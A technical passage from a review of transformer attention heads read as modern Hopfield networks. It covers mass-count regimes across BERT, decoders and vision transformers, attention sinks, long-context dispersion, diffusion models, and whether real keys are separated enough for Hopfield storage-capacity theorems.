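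A 573-million-parameter Llama-style model that the same team trained from scratch shows global averaging more clearly. Every head in its first layer had a rescaled entropy close to 1 throughout training, so these heads would belong to class I. In the other layers, entropy generally fell during training, and the heads in deeper layers diverged from one another earlier than those in shallow layers. In BERT-small, by contrast, the middle layers settled first and the last layers kept changing.

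Hegazy and colleagues sorted the 100 heads in the five repeated blocks of their recurrent transformer. They labelled 86 heads general, 7 broad and 2 sharp, and found 3 that attend mainly to the previous token and 2 that attend mainly to the token itself. A summary in the same paper gives different totals for the specialists (14 previous-token, 8 broad and 11 self-attending), but most heads are unspecialised either way. Mean entropy fell from 3.00 nats on the first pass to 2.77 on the fourth and then rose to 2.82, equivalent to attending evenly to about 20, 16 and 17 keys. The weights are identical on every pass, so this small dip comes entirely from changes in the vectors the blocks receive.

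None of this suggests much global averaging. Over the positions of a 1,024-token text, a head that attended equally to every available key would have a mean entropy of 5.9 nats. The broad head the paper singles out has 4.87, equivalent to attending equally to about 130 keys. However, the 100 heads don't include those in the first block, which runs once before the repeated blocks, and in other decoders the first layer is the broadest.

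Nazaraliyev and colleagues made the measurements closest to the mass count. They counted the keys needed for 95% of the attention weight over 256 generated tokens, using samples from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The first four layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the first seven of Qwen3-32B and the first five of Gemma-2-27B needed the most keys. Later layers needed fewer, but the number varied widely among heads in the same layer. In the ninth layer of Qwen3-32B, one group of heads reached about 3,500 keys, while three other groups needed comparatively few.

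In many recent decoders, several heads share one set of keys and differ only in their queries, whereas each BERT head has its own keys. Heads that share keys have the same stored patterns and, at the same β, the same fixed points. If one of them attends broadly and another narrowly at the same token, the mass count would put them in different regimes only because their queries start in different places.

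Other studies agree about the first layer but not about what follows:

- *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) counted the keys that cover 75% of the weight in hundreds of Wikipedia samples, and found the first layer clearly the least concentrated.
- *ProxyAttn* (2025) also found a very dense first layer, in a Llama model reading 8,000 tokens. In the other layers, different heads largely favoured the same tokens and differed mainly in how many they used.
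- *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) measured a LLaMA model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Layer 1 had the highest entropy, 2.787, but several of layers 7 to 10 were also among the highest.
- In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), entropy decreased with depth in a few selected cases, which the paper considers too few for general conclusions.

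A broad first layer is therefore the BERT finding most likely to hold for decoders. The middle layers vary between decoders and may be narrow, as in BERT, or relatively broad, as in the LLaMA model.

### Longer contexts

Adding keys can change a head's class even if the head treats the relevant key exactly as before. Suppose one key's score, after multiplication by β, exceeds all the others by g, and the other n − 1 keys tie. The favoured key's weight is

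1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−g)).

This reaches 0.90 when g is at least ln(9(n − 1)), which is 8.4 for 512 keys and 13.3 for 65,536. A head with g = 8.5 has a mass count of 1 among 512 keys. Among 65,536 keys, the favoured key gets 7% of the weight and the mass count is about 58,500, so the head goes from class IV to class I.

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) gives the general result that if the scores stay within a fixed range, every softmax weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the gap needed to stay focused grows with the logarithm of n. *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (2026) credits this effect, called attention dispersion, to Veličković and colleagues.

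One remedy, SSMax, multiplies the scores by s ln n, where s is a tuned constant. In the example, the favoured key's advantage over each rival then becomes n^(sg) instead of e^g, so it grows faster than the number of rivals if sg is greater than 1. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) studied a model that searches collections of documents up to the million-token scale. It traced the model's failures on large collections to dispersion, then tried SSMax with a starting value of 0.43 for s. At that value, any g above 2.3 is enough at every length. The paper also tested shortlisting documents, which keeps most tokens out of the softmax.

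How fast β has to grow depends on the keys. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) studies keys that point in random directions in d dimensions, where a longer context is more likely to contain a key very close to the query. Its critical β grows as n^(2/(d−1)). If β grows more slowly, attention averages over an ever larger number of keys. At the critical rate, a few keys close to the query get most of the weight, and if β grows faster, the nearest key gets nearly all of it. These three outcomes resemble the Hopfield regimes, but they describe a single pass. For d = 64, going from 512 to 65,536 keys raises the critical β by about 17%, whereas β proportional to ln n would rise by 78%. The theory applies to very large n and random keys, so the 17% is only a rough guide to real heads.

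In real text, counts rise with length, but more slowly than the number of keys. *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (Lufkin, Dawes and colleagues, 2026) measures the smallest set of keys that holds a share p of the weight, which is the mass count when p = 0.90. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, run on six fiction books, the set grew on average as a power of the context length, with an exponent below 1 that depended on p. Growth was slower than proportional in all ten of the model's full-attention layers, though heads differed considerably in set size and growth rate. In a second model, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B, the sets also grew more slowly than the context but followed a power law less closely.

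The raw count therefore rises with length while the share falls. For example, if a count of 231 at 512 tokens grew as the 0.7th power of the length, it would be about 6,900 at 65,536 tokens. The head would use 30 times as many keys, but its share would fall from 45% to 11%, and its class would change from II to III.

This doesn't contradict the dispersion theorem, which describes what happens as the context grows without limit and scores stay bounded. Dispersion can require a very long context, since a key that scores 20 above more than 50 million equally scored keys still gets 90% of the weight. Many of the tokens added in a longer text may also score far below the relevant ones and so get little weight.

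*Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) also found that the number of tokens needed rises with context length while the fraction falls, using a test based on the model's predictions. It gave the model increasingly long contexts for the same target words and measured how many tokens each attention operation had to keep to preserve the model's performance. Rescaling the kept weights to sum to 1 could greatly reduce that number, so a head's mass count may overstate how many keys it needs.

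Each query uses only a small share of the earlier keys, but the head selects a different subset each time. In texts of about 260,000 tokens, Lufkin and colleagues combined the subsets from successive queries and found that, with enough queries, they covered nearly all the earlier keys.

### Induction and retrieval heads

An induction head copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If "Ada Lovelace" has already appeared in a text, the head's query at a later "Ada" matches the key of "Lovelace", which makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace". This requires the key of "Lovelace" to contain information about the token before it, which a previous-token head in an earlier layer can supply.

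Every token that once followed "Ada" has that fact encoded in its key, so these keys partly resemble one another and could form a metastable state in Hopfield terms. With five earlier occurrences and equal weights, the mass count is 5, which puts a query at position 2,000 well inside class IV. But if a common word such as "the" makes up 5% of the text, about 100 tokens have followed it by that position. An even average over them has a mass count of 90, or 4.5% of the visible keys, which is class III.

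A head can narrow the choice by matching more than one token. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) looked for this in all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, using 100 passages of 2,048 tokens and excluding attention sinks. Keys that followed an earlier match received 1.71 times as much attention as other keys at the same distance for the shortest matches, and 4.6 times as much for the longest. But classic one-token induction accounted for less than 2% of the attention, so on ordinary prose, an induction head's median count may mostly describe tokens on which it has nothing to copy. A text with many repeated names or phrases would be a better test of the head's class.

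Retrieval heads, which attend to tokens far back in a long text, are even harder to classify, since the two earlier examples fell in classes II and IV at the same context length. *Full Attention Strikes Back* examined two Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters, one for programming and one for reasoning. In both, retrieval heads were a small minority concentrated in the later layers, while most heads relied on nearby tokens or sinks.

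The paper also describes head behaviour as highly stable across inputs. This is compatible with the finding of Xu and colleagues that a head's breadth depends on the input, because the two measure different things. The same head can do the retrieving on every input but need one key for one question and hundreds for another. "Induction" and "retrieval" describe what a head looks for, not how many keys it uses.

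### Heads that rest on the first token

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the sink at the first token takes about 46.7% of the weight on average in decoders with standard attention, but only 4.8% in models trained with an output gate. The gate multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1. A gated head can therefore reduce its output directly, so it has less need for a sink.

The sink adjustment removes the first token's weight, rescales the others to sum to 1, and divides the new count by t − 1. The table shows three heads at position 500 that each put 92% of their weight on the first token.

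| Where the other 8% goes | Count with first token | Count without it | Class without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 1 | 1 | IV |
| The last 40 keys, evenly | 1 | 36 | III |
| All 499 other keys, evenly | 1 | 450 | I |

All three heads have a count of 1 and are in class IV when the first token is included, but their counts range from one key to nearly all the earlier keys when it is excluded.

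If the 46.7% average treats every head and query equally, up to 52% of queries could have at least 90% of their attention weight on the first token, which alone would give them a count of 1. The true share could be much lower, even zero, because the average would be the same if every query had 46.7% of its weight there.

Removing the sink can expose another kind of uninformative attention. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* found that in Mistral-7B, about a sixth of the remaining weight falls on commas, articles, line breaks and similar tokens at least 65 positions back. This attention comes mostly from first-layer heads and contributes almost nothing that the model uses. The mass count leaves out only the last tenth of the weight, so if a head puts a sixth of its weight on such tokens, the count must include some of them. Part of the first layer's breadth may therefore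 be as uninformative as the narrowness that a sink produces.

Sinks also make the entropy maps of Qwen3 and Llama harder to interpret, because the maps include the first token. At position 500, a head that spreads its weight evenly has a rescaled entropy of 1. Putting 46.7% of the weight on the first token lowers this to 0.64, and putting 92% there lowers it to 0.12, even if the head still spreads the rest evenly over the other keys. The heads that Chen and colleagues identified as consistently low in entropy mostly showed sink behaviour. Growing sinks could therefore explain some of the sharp drop in entropy after the first layers, without any change in how selectively the heads treat the rest of the text.

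## Vision transformers: regimes over image patches

In a vision transformer, a head's stored patterns are the keys of the image patches and the class token, a learned summary token. With the usual 196 patches, each head has 197 stored patterns. Every query can attend to all of them, so the cut-offs need no correction for position, unlike those for GPT-style models.

| Class | Median mass count at N = 197 |
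|---|---|
| I | 99 or more |
| II | 25 to 98 |
| III | 7 to 24 |
| IV | 1 to 6 |

A head that averages all 197 keys evenly has a mass count of 178. Cut-offs that grow with N suit images better than text, because raising the resolution divides the same scene into more patches. At 384 by 384 pixels there are 577 keys, but an object that fills a fifth of the image still covers a fifth of the patches, so a head that averages over that object stays in class II.

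*Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that in several pretrained models, the normalisation step just before attention brings the class token's similarity to the patch tokens close to zero. The class token may therefore be easy to retrieve on its own, although this also depends on the key matrix, which is applied after the normalisation. Many studies leave the class token out and rescale the other weights. With the remaining 196 keys, the ranges in the table stay the same.

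### How far a head looks and how many patches it uses

Most measurements of vision transformers concern attention distance, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced for these models. It is the attention-weighted average distance across the image between a query's patch and the patches it attends to. The mass count, by contrast, does not depend on where the patches are. The table compares four simple heads on a 14-by-14 grid, with distances in patch widths, averaged over all queries.

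| What each query attends to | Mean distance | Median count | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own patch | 0 | 1 | IV |
| The 5-by-5 block around it, evenly | 1.8 | 23 | III |
| The whole image, evenly | 7.3 | 177 | I |
| The top-left patch | 10.1 | 1 | IV |

The head with the longest attention distance uses a single patch, so a long distance is not evidence of global averaging. Papers on vision transformers often call a head "global" because it attends to distant patches, whether or not it uses many patches.

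Some heads favour one fixed part of the image. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined the class token's attention in a 12-layer model for chest X-rays. It labelled a head spurious if top-left corner patches received, on average, more than twice as much attention as central patches. The average ratio was 57.5 among the spurious heads and 0.77 among the others. The paper links the bias to annotations on the images, so these heads seem to have learned a shortcut.

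Ordinary heads that attend to nearby patches may also tend to have narrow attention. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) compared two groups of heads in each of four models, and in all four, the group that attended nearer also had lower entropy. In DINOv3 ViT-B, a recent self-supervised encoder, that group attended 0.87 patches nearer and had 0.30 nats less entropy, which makes its entropy count about a quarter smaller. Each group had only one or two heads, so this is weak evidence.

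*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) controlled distance directly by restricting the patches' attention in a chosen block, either to a radius of one or two patches or to everything outside that radius. Allowing only near attention disrupted the models' ability to recognise shapes from the arrangement of their parts, especially in the middle blocks, while allowing only far attention had little effect. Distant attention therefore matters for this task, but the experiment doesn't show whether it has to be broad, because the near-only condition blocks attention to a single distant patch as well as averaging over a wide area.

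### Distance and breadth by layer

No published study appears to have sorted the heads of a vision transformer into the four classes. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* tests its Hopfield-based attention layer in a vision transformer and reports better image recognition, but it doesn't classify trained heads. The available measurements of attention distance and entropy suggest that deeper layers usually attend over longer distances and often to more patches, though the training method can change both patterns.

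The early evidence covers only attention distance. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) averaged each head's attention distance over 5,000 images. Their models were all trained on labelled images, in most cases about 300 million of them. In the two lowest layers, some heads attended to nearby patches and others to distant ones, while all heads in the two highest layers attended to distant ones. When the two largest models were trained only on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images, their lower layers did not learn to attend locally.

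*Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (Santiago Toledo and Martínez, 2026) measures both distance and entropy in a small model with 8 layers of 8 heads, trained on images cut into 64 patches. With basic training on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, even the narrowest head had an entropy equivalent to about 10 patches, and neither measure had a clear trend with depth. With three common training techniques added, both measures generally rose with depth. The narrowest head was then in the first layer, with an entropy equivalent to 1.2 patches, and its attention hardly extended beyond the query's own patch.

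One of the three techniques, CutMix, accounts for the change. It pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, so the model must classify images from partial views. Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained a model with each of the eight combinations of techniques and recorded the shortest distance of any head as a share of the grid's diagonal. This was at most 0.024 in the four models trained with CutMix and at least 0.210 in the other four. Uniform attention over the whole grid would give 0.418. AutoAugment, another of the techniques, raised accuracy about as much as CutMix when used alone but did not produce such local heads. The models have only 2.4 million parameters, and each combination had only one training run.

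*Growing to See* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on current encoders. The team trained 24-layer models with two self-supervised methods, which need no labels. Masked autoencoding (MAE) hides three quarters of the patches and trains the model to reconstruct them. DINOv3 trains a model to give matching outputs for different crops of an image and to predict features of hidden patches. The team measured distance and entropy on 12,419 ImageNet images, excluding the class token.

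In the DINOv3-style model, attention distance was shortest around layer 11, where attention was also narrow. Distance and entropy then rose through much of the rest of the network. This partly resembles BERT, where attention is narrowest in the middle layers and broader again in the last layers. In the MAE model, distance and entropy varied between layers without a recurring pattern.

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues also trained networks that started with four layers and grew by copying existing layers, four at a time. These networks ended with the same architecture and saw the same number of images, but the narrow phase of the DINOv3-style model moved forward to about layers 3 to 6. Growing the MAE model by copying its last four layers each time produced a four-layer cycle, in which attention was broad in the first layer of each group and narrowest in the third. The cycle persisted when training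 continued for ten times as long. A layer's depth alone therefore does not determine how broad its attention is, even when the final architecture, data and objective are the same. The DINOv3-style models trained only on ImageNet and omitted some features of the released DINOv3, whose layers may behave differently.

### What the training objective changes

Contrastive training teaches a model to give similar outputs for two views of the same image and different outputs for different images. In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared it with masked-image training, using two ImageNet-trained models with the same architecture. The contrastive model attended much farther, especially in its later layers, while the masked-image model attended mainly to nearby and similar patches. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision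 Transformers* (2024) derives a similar difference mathematically.

Park and colleagues also found that in the later layers of the contrastive model, queries from different parts of an image had almost identical attention maps. They measured this with the normalised mutual information between query positions and attended positions, which is 0 if every query attends in the same way and 1 if each query attends only to its own distinct patch.

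If all queries get the same weights, a single update takes them to the same point, much as repeated updates do under global averaging. But the shared weights can still be concentrated on part of the image, and in the examples Park and colleagues show, they follow the shape of an object. If every query attended only to the top-left patch, the mutual information would also be 0, yet the head would be in class IV.

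Changing the training loss can also change where individual heads attend. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026) trained a model with the method of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. In attention maps averaged over ImageNet images, the heads in the last layer mostly favoured the centre. With two added loss terms that tie attention to chosen regions, different heads favoured different parts of the image. These maps can't provide mass counts, though, because a head that selects one patch in each image can still have a broad average.

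### Similar patches as metastable groups

A metastable state needs a group of keys that lie close together and far from the rest. Neighbouring patches of sky or fur are natural candidates because they share colour and texture. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also found that, in a trained vision transformer, patches closer together in the image tend to have more similar position vectors. Content and position can therefore both bring the keys of neighbouring patches together, so it is hard to tell which of the two a head is using.

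There is good evidence that these models represent groups of patches. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier, called a probe, to decide from two patches' vectors whether the patches belong to the same object. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The best probes reached 90.2% for DINOv2-Large, 84.2% for a supervised model and 76.3% for MAE, so the strength of the grouping depends on the training objective. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) also found that patches of one object develop highly similar features.

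The probe combines the two vectors through a pair of learned matrices, as a head does when it computes a score, so a head could in principle use the same information. But the probe uses the full vector of each patch, and a head's key matrix may discard what distinguishes one object from another.

Attention within objects is more direct evidence, but still ambiguous. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) measured how much attention an object's patches give to the same object, to a second object and to the background, and recorded the highest share among the 12 heads in each layer. Attention within the object peaked first, in the early layers, followed by attention to the second object and then to the background. Since an object's patches are usually neighbours, a head that averages a small window around each query would also give a high share of its attention to the same object.

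Several tests could separate the two explanations:

- **Equal distances.** Compare patches inside and outside the object that are equally far from the query. A head that averages by distance alone gives them equal weight.
- **Moved content.** Rearrange the image so that similar patches are scattered. A head that groups by content should follow them to their new positions.
- **Object size.** Compare images with small and large objects. An even average over an object of 6 patches has a mass count of 6 (class IV), while an object of 60 patches gives 54 (class II). A head with a fixed window would have the same count in both images.
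- **Repeated updates.** Hold the keys still and iterate from several patches of one object. If the group has a metastable state, these queries should settle near the mean of the group's keys, and queries from other objects should settle elsewhere.

Showing a metastable state in the theory's sense requires repeated updates. The object-size test also shows a weakness in the classes, because a head that always averages over the query's object would change class with the object's size.

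### Hopfield studies of image generators

Two 2026 studies apply Hopfield theory to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. Cho, Han and Jin (2026), in *Balancing Fidelity and Diversity in Diffusion Models via Symmetric Attention Decomposition*, studied self-attention in SDXL, a text-to-image model. They split its matrix of query-key products into a symmetric part, which stays the same when rows and columns are exchanged, and a skew-symmetric part, which changes sign.

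The symmetric part defines an energy like that of Hopfield's original network. In this analysis, each pattern consists of one feature's values at every position in the image, rather than a key. Cho and colleagues measured the energy of the retrieved features and how well each feature aligned with the pull of the symmetric part.

Across 10,000 images generated from ten captions, higher alignment went with higher aesthetic scores (a rank correlation of 0.30) and less variety (−0.30). Alignment had almost no correlation (−0.07) with ImageReward, a score trained on human preferences. Yet across 1,000 captions, the 20% of images with the highest alignment averaged 0.69 on ImageReward, while the 20% with the lowest averaged −0.05. Some of that gap may arise because some captions describe scenes that are harder to draw.

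Cho and colleagues then strengthened the skew-symmetric part. The fifth of images with the worst ImageReward scores improved by up to 0.53 points, while the best fifth lost up to 0.19. They argue that the change frees poor images from metastable mixtures, by which they mean incoherent blends of distinct patterns, not averages of similar ones. But almost any change would tend to improve unusually bad images and worsen unusually good ones. They also infer the mixtures from the stability measures instead of following updates to a fixed point.

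In *Guidance Ends When Reading Ends*, Kim (2026) compared softmax attention with a sparse version that can give keys exactly zero weight. In theory, the sparse version returns a single stored pattern once β is large enough relative to the query gap. In SDXL and two FLUX models, the difference between the two outputs pointed mostly in the direction of the sparse output at every sampling step. Amplifying this component during the early steps raised SDXL's score on GenEval, a test of how well images match their prompts, from 0.545 to 0.619.

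Kim also tracked how much attention image queries gave to the text. In models that process text and image tokens together, such as FLUX, this attention fell during the first few steps and then levelled off. Neither study counts the keys a head uses or assigns heads to regimes.

An image-recognition model processes a finished picture once, while a diffusion model runs its network repeatedly on a picture that starts as noise. The queries and keys change between steps, so these runs are not repeated Hopfield updates, and a head could move between classes while generating one image. In the SDXL layers that Kim modified, the keys all come from the text, so similar image patches can't form metastable groups there. The self-attention layers that Cho and colleagues studied are closer to those in a vision transformer, since their keys come from positions in the image.

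## Whether real keys are separated enough for the theory

Attention distances, entropies and mass counts describe where attention goes, but the theory guarantees single-pattern retrieval only for a key whose separation Δ from the other keys exceeds a threshold. Ramsauer and colleagues use a theorem about storage capacity to argue that a very large number of patterns can meet this requirement.

### The capacity theorem

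The theorem concerns patterns that point in random directions in d dimensions and all have the same length, M = K√(d − 1), where K is a constant. With probability at least 1 − p, the network can store

N ≥ √p · c^((d−1)/4)

of them. A pattern counts as stored if it lies in a ball with exactly one fixed point, every state in the ball converges to that point, and the ball doesn't overlap any other pattern's ball. The base c depends on the other quantities:

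- a = (2/(d − 1)) · (1 + ln(2βK²p(d − 1)))
- b = 2K²β/5
- c = b/W(b·eᵃ), where W is the Lambert function, the inverse of w·e^w.

Ramsauer and colleagues evaluate c in two settings, both with β = 1 and p = 0.001.

| d | K | Pattern length | c | Guaranteed number of patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 13.1 | 3.1546 | 7.4 |
| 75 | 1 | 8.6 | 1.3718 | 10.96 |

The guarantee therefore covers about 7 patterns in 20 dimensions and just under 11 in 75. It grows exponentially with dimension but starts very low because √p is only 0.032. Each extra dimension multiplies the guarantee by about c^(1/4), which is 1.33 in the first setting and 1.08 in the second. It passes 512 patterns at d = 36 in the first setting and at d = 130 in the second. Accepting a much higher risk of failure helps little, since p = 0.5 raises the guarantee at d = 75 only to about 23.

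Substituting the definition of c gives an equivalent form that is easier to apply to attention heads:

N ≥ exp(βM²/(10c)) / √(2eβM²).

The guarantee grows quickly only if βM² does. In the theorem, β stays fixed while M² grows in proportion to d − 1. In a standard transformer, β falls as 1/√d_k. With the same K, βM² then grows only as √d_k, and the guarantee grows roughly exponentially in √d_k.

For a BERT-sized head, with d_k = 64 and β = 1/8, the formula gives 0.46 patterns at a key length of 12, which guarantees nothing. It gives 2.6 at a length of 20 and reaches 512 only at a length of about 38. The true capacity for random keys is much higher. Checking the single-pattern condition directly shows that 512 random keys of length 20 all satisfy it with a probability above 99.9%. The theorem's small numbers are therefore weak lower bounds and don't show that a head can hold only a few keys.

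Lucibello and Mézard (2023), in *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories*, calculated exact thresholds for retrieving a typical pattern when the dimension is very large. They also gave lower bounds for the harder requirement of retrieving every pattern. Their results for Gaussian patterns, whose lengths vary, differ qualitatively from those for patterns of equal length. Both kinds of pattern are random, unlike the keys of a real text.

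### A BERT-sized head

For a BERT head reading 512 tokens, β = 1/8 and N = 512, so the single-pattern condition's threshold for Δ depends only on M, the length of the longest key.

If each component of a key has variance 1, as Vaswani and colleagues assumed when they chose β, a typical key has length 8, which makes the threshold 122.0. A key of length 8 that is orthogonal to all the others has a separation of only 64. It could reach 122 only if its cosine with every other key were −0.91 or lower, and at most one key in a head can meet this condition.

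For keys of length 12, the separation threshold is 128.5 and a key's product with itself is 144, so its product with any other key can be at most 15.5, a cosine of 0.108. This limit is strict in 64 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.125. About a fifth of random pairs exceed it, so a random key would typically have about 100 neighbours that are too close.

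If all keys have the same length, the condition depends only on N and βM²:

βM²(1 − cosine) ≥ 2/N + ln(2(N − 1)NβM²).

The table gives the largest cosine a key can have with any other key while still meeting the condition. It includes heads with d_k = 128, a common size in recent models.

| d_k | Key length | βM² | Largest cosine, 512 keys | Largest cosine, 8,192 keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 8 | −0.91 | Impossible |
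| 64 | 12 | 18 | 0.11 | −0.20 |
| 128 | 15 | 20 | 0.19 | −0.09 |
| 128 | 20 | 35 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

The proof also requires the query to start within 1/(βNM) of its key. This distance is 0.0020 for keys of length 8 and 0.0013 for keys of length 12 (about one nine-thousandth of the key's length), so the query must be practically a copy of the key.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a key that fails them may still have its own fixed point. Keys of length 8, however, would have no fixed points dominated by one key even if all 512 were mutually orthogonal, which would need 512 dimensions. Solving for the fixed points directly in that case shows that such points first appear at βM² ≈ 9.4, and keys of length 8 have βM² = 8. At length 12, βM² is 18, and individual retrieval is possible if the keys are spread out well enough.

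### Separation depends on the choice of origin

The condition is difficult to apply to a trained head for a more basic reason. Adding the same vector u to every key changes the separations but not the attention weights, as the earlier one-dimensional example showed.

For example, the keys (3, 0) and (0, 3) each have a separation of 9. Adding (10, 0) to both gives (13, 0) and (10, 3). The dot product of each key with itself is 169 for the first and 109 for the second, and their dot product with each other is 130. The first key's separation is therefore 39 and the second's is −21, so the second can no longer meet the condition at any β. Yet the shift doesn't change the attention weights for any query.

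In general, the shift changes key i's margin over key j by uᵀ(x_i − x_j) and key j's margin over key i by the opposite amount. The two margins add up to the squared distance between the keys, which doesn't depend on the origin, so if two keys are too close, no shift can give both a large separation.

Many transformers add a learned bias vector to every key. This shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, which does not change the attention weights, as *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) proves. Training therefore does not favour any particular value of the bias. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) changed the key biases in RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, and in two sizes of the text model BART. The models' final vectors for 100 sentences stayed the same to within 10⁻⁵, while changing the query or value biases made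 the models much worse.

Many recent models instead rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position. A bias added before the rotation therefore doesn't shift all keys equally, but adding the same vector to every key after the rotation still leaves the attention weights unchanged.

Subtracting the mean key from every key could make the comparison between heads more consistent. This convention is reasonable, but the model's behaviour doesn't show that it is the correct one.

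### The query gap and the attention weights

The query gap avoids the origin problem because a common shift adds the same amount to a query's highest and second-highest products. Rescaling keys and queries by inverse factors doesn't change it either. If c now stands for the gap, the largest attention weight satisfies

1/(1 + (N − 1)e^(−βc)) ≤ largest weight ≤ 1/(1 + e^(−βc)).

The lower limit is the earlier formula for one favoured key when all the other keys tie, and the upper limit is the case where only one other key gets significant weight. With N = 512 and β = 1/8, a gap of 67.5 guarantees that one key gets at least 90% of the weight, so the mass count is 1. A gap below 17.6 makes a mass count of 1 impossible. Between these values, the count depends on how many other keys score close to the second-highest.

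Ramsauer and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the output. In a head whose values are its keys, one update ends within 2M(N − 1)e^(−βc) of the winning key. With keys of length 12 and a gap of 100, this is at most 0.046. The result doesn't require the query to be near the key or the key to be well separated, so the query gap predicts a real head's weights more directly.

Δ alone is a poor guide to the attention weights. Even when Δ is large, a query halfway between two perfectly separated keys gives both the same weight, and the earlier examples with very long queries had narrow attention despite a small Δ.

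*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) makes a similar distinction between storing many items and selecting the right ones. It studies how many key dimensions a model needs in total for its queries to select the correct items in any context. A proof that a memory can store many patterns doesn't show that learned queries can retrieve them.

### Measured lengths and angles

In *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied how many stored tokens a program can discard without changing a model's attention much. In 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Ministral 3, they found maximum key and query lengths of about 15 to 20 in heads with d_k = 128. By the earlier table, the cosine between two such keys could be at most 0.19 to 0.53 in a 512-token text, and at most −0.09 to 0.37 in an 8,192-token text.

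The study doesn't report cosines between keys, but it describes keys and queries as lying in fairly narrow cones. Keys in a narrow cone have high cosines with one another, so many probably fail the separation condition as they stand.

Some of this similarity may come from a shared offset. Suppose every key has length 17, and a component of length 15 is common to all of them. The average cosine is then about 0.78, well above the limit of 0.36 for 512 keys of this length. Removing the common component leaves keys of length 8, since 17² − 15² = 8². With d_k = 128, the separation threshold for keys of this length is 168.6, but their largest possible separation is 128. The keys therefore still fail after the offset is removed, because they are now too short rather than too similar in direction.

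Work on compressing stored keys provides evidence for shared offsets. *Accurate KV Cache Quantization with Outlier Tokens Tracing* (2025) analyses key components in which most tokens have similar large values and a few have values near zero. The few exceptions make compression harder because they widen the range of values to be represented. The large value shared by the other tokens is a problem for the Hopfield reading because it raises the cosines between keys without helping the head tell them apart.

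Chen and colleagues also compared the mean query with the mean key. The two point in roughly opposite directions in Llama 3.1, where the average cosine between them ranged from −0.58 to −0.73 across the four layers measured, and in Ministral 3, where it ranged from −0.61 to −0.72. In Qwen3, the cosines were much closer to zero, between −0.15 and 0.07, so not all transformers have opposed means.

Chen and colleagues found that cosines between individual queries and keys were mostly small after they excluded the first token, which often acts as an attention sink. Their reported ranges leave out the highest and lowest 0.1% of cosines. With about 8,000 keys, each 0.1% is about eight keys per query, so the ranges could omit every query's best match. However, they also cite earlier measurements and state that near-perfect alignment doesn't occur in practice. A query within 0.0013 of its key would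 have a cosine of almost exactly 1.

The proof needs each query to be extremely close to its own key. Shifting all the keys by the same vector could bring the average key closer to the average query, but it can bring every key close enough to its query only if all the queries differ from their keys by almost the same vector. Ordinary heads are unlikely to satisfy such a precise requirement.

A query can still attend mostly to one key when the cosine between them is small. One of 8,192 keys is guaranteed 90% of the attention weight only if its score exceeds every other score by about 11.2. The key's cosine with the query must then exceed every other key's by 0.56 if queries and keys have length 15, or by 0.32 if they have length 20. The cosine ranges that Chen and colleagues measured are typically wide enough for this.

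### Keys use fewer directions than the theory assumes

Balasubramanian (2026), in *All Routes Lead to Collapse*, measured key geometry in nine GPT-2 and Pythia models on 150 Wikipedia sequences of 128 tokens. For each layer, the study calculated the share of variation in distances between keys that eight directions could explain. In GPT-2 small, the average was 77%, compared with 29% for random Gaussian keys with the same number of dimensions. Across the nine models, the averages ranged from 57% to 89%, all well above the random baseline.

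If eight of a head's 64 directions contain 77% of the variance, the keys are effectively spread over at most about 13 dimensions. (This is the participation ratio of the variances, which is highest when the variance is even within the eight directions and within the other 56.) Random vectors are much more likely to point in similar directions in 13 dimensions than in 64. With 512 keys and β = 1/8, a typical key needs a length of about 14 to meet the single-pattern condition in 64 dimensions, and about 23 in 13 dimensions.

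Keys also vary in length. In the same study, the standard deviation of key length averaged 15% of the mean in GPT-2 small and 31% in GPT-2 XL. Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, divided the largest squared key length by the average squared length in each of 5,888 heads from 16 language models. The ratio averaged 1.5, and in 99.8% of heads it was at most 5 for 256-token texts. Randomly initialised models had about the same average, so training largely preserves how even the lengths are.

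The two results are compatible. A ratio of 1.5 means that the longest key is about 22% longer than a key of average squared length. This difference is modest, but it can make the shorter key's separation negative. If the cosine between the two keys is above 0.82, the shorter key has a larger dot product with the longer key than with itself.

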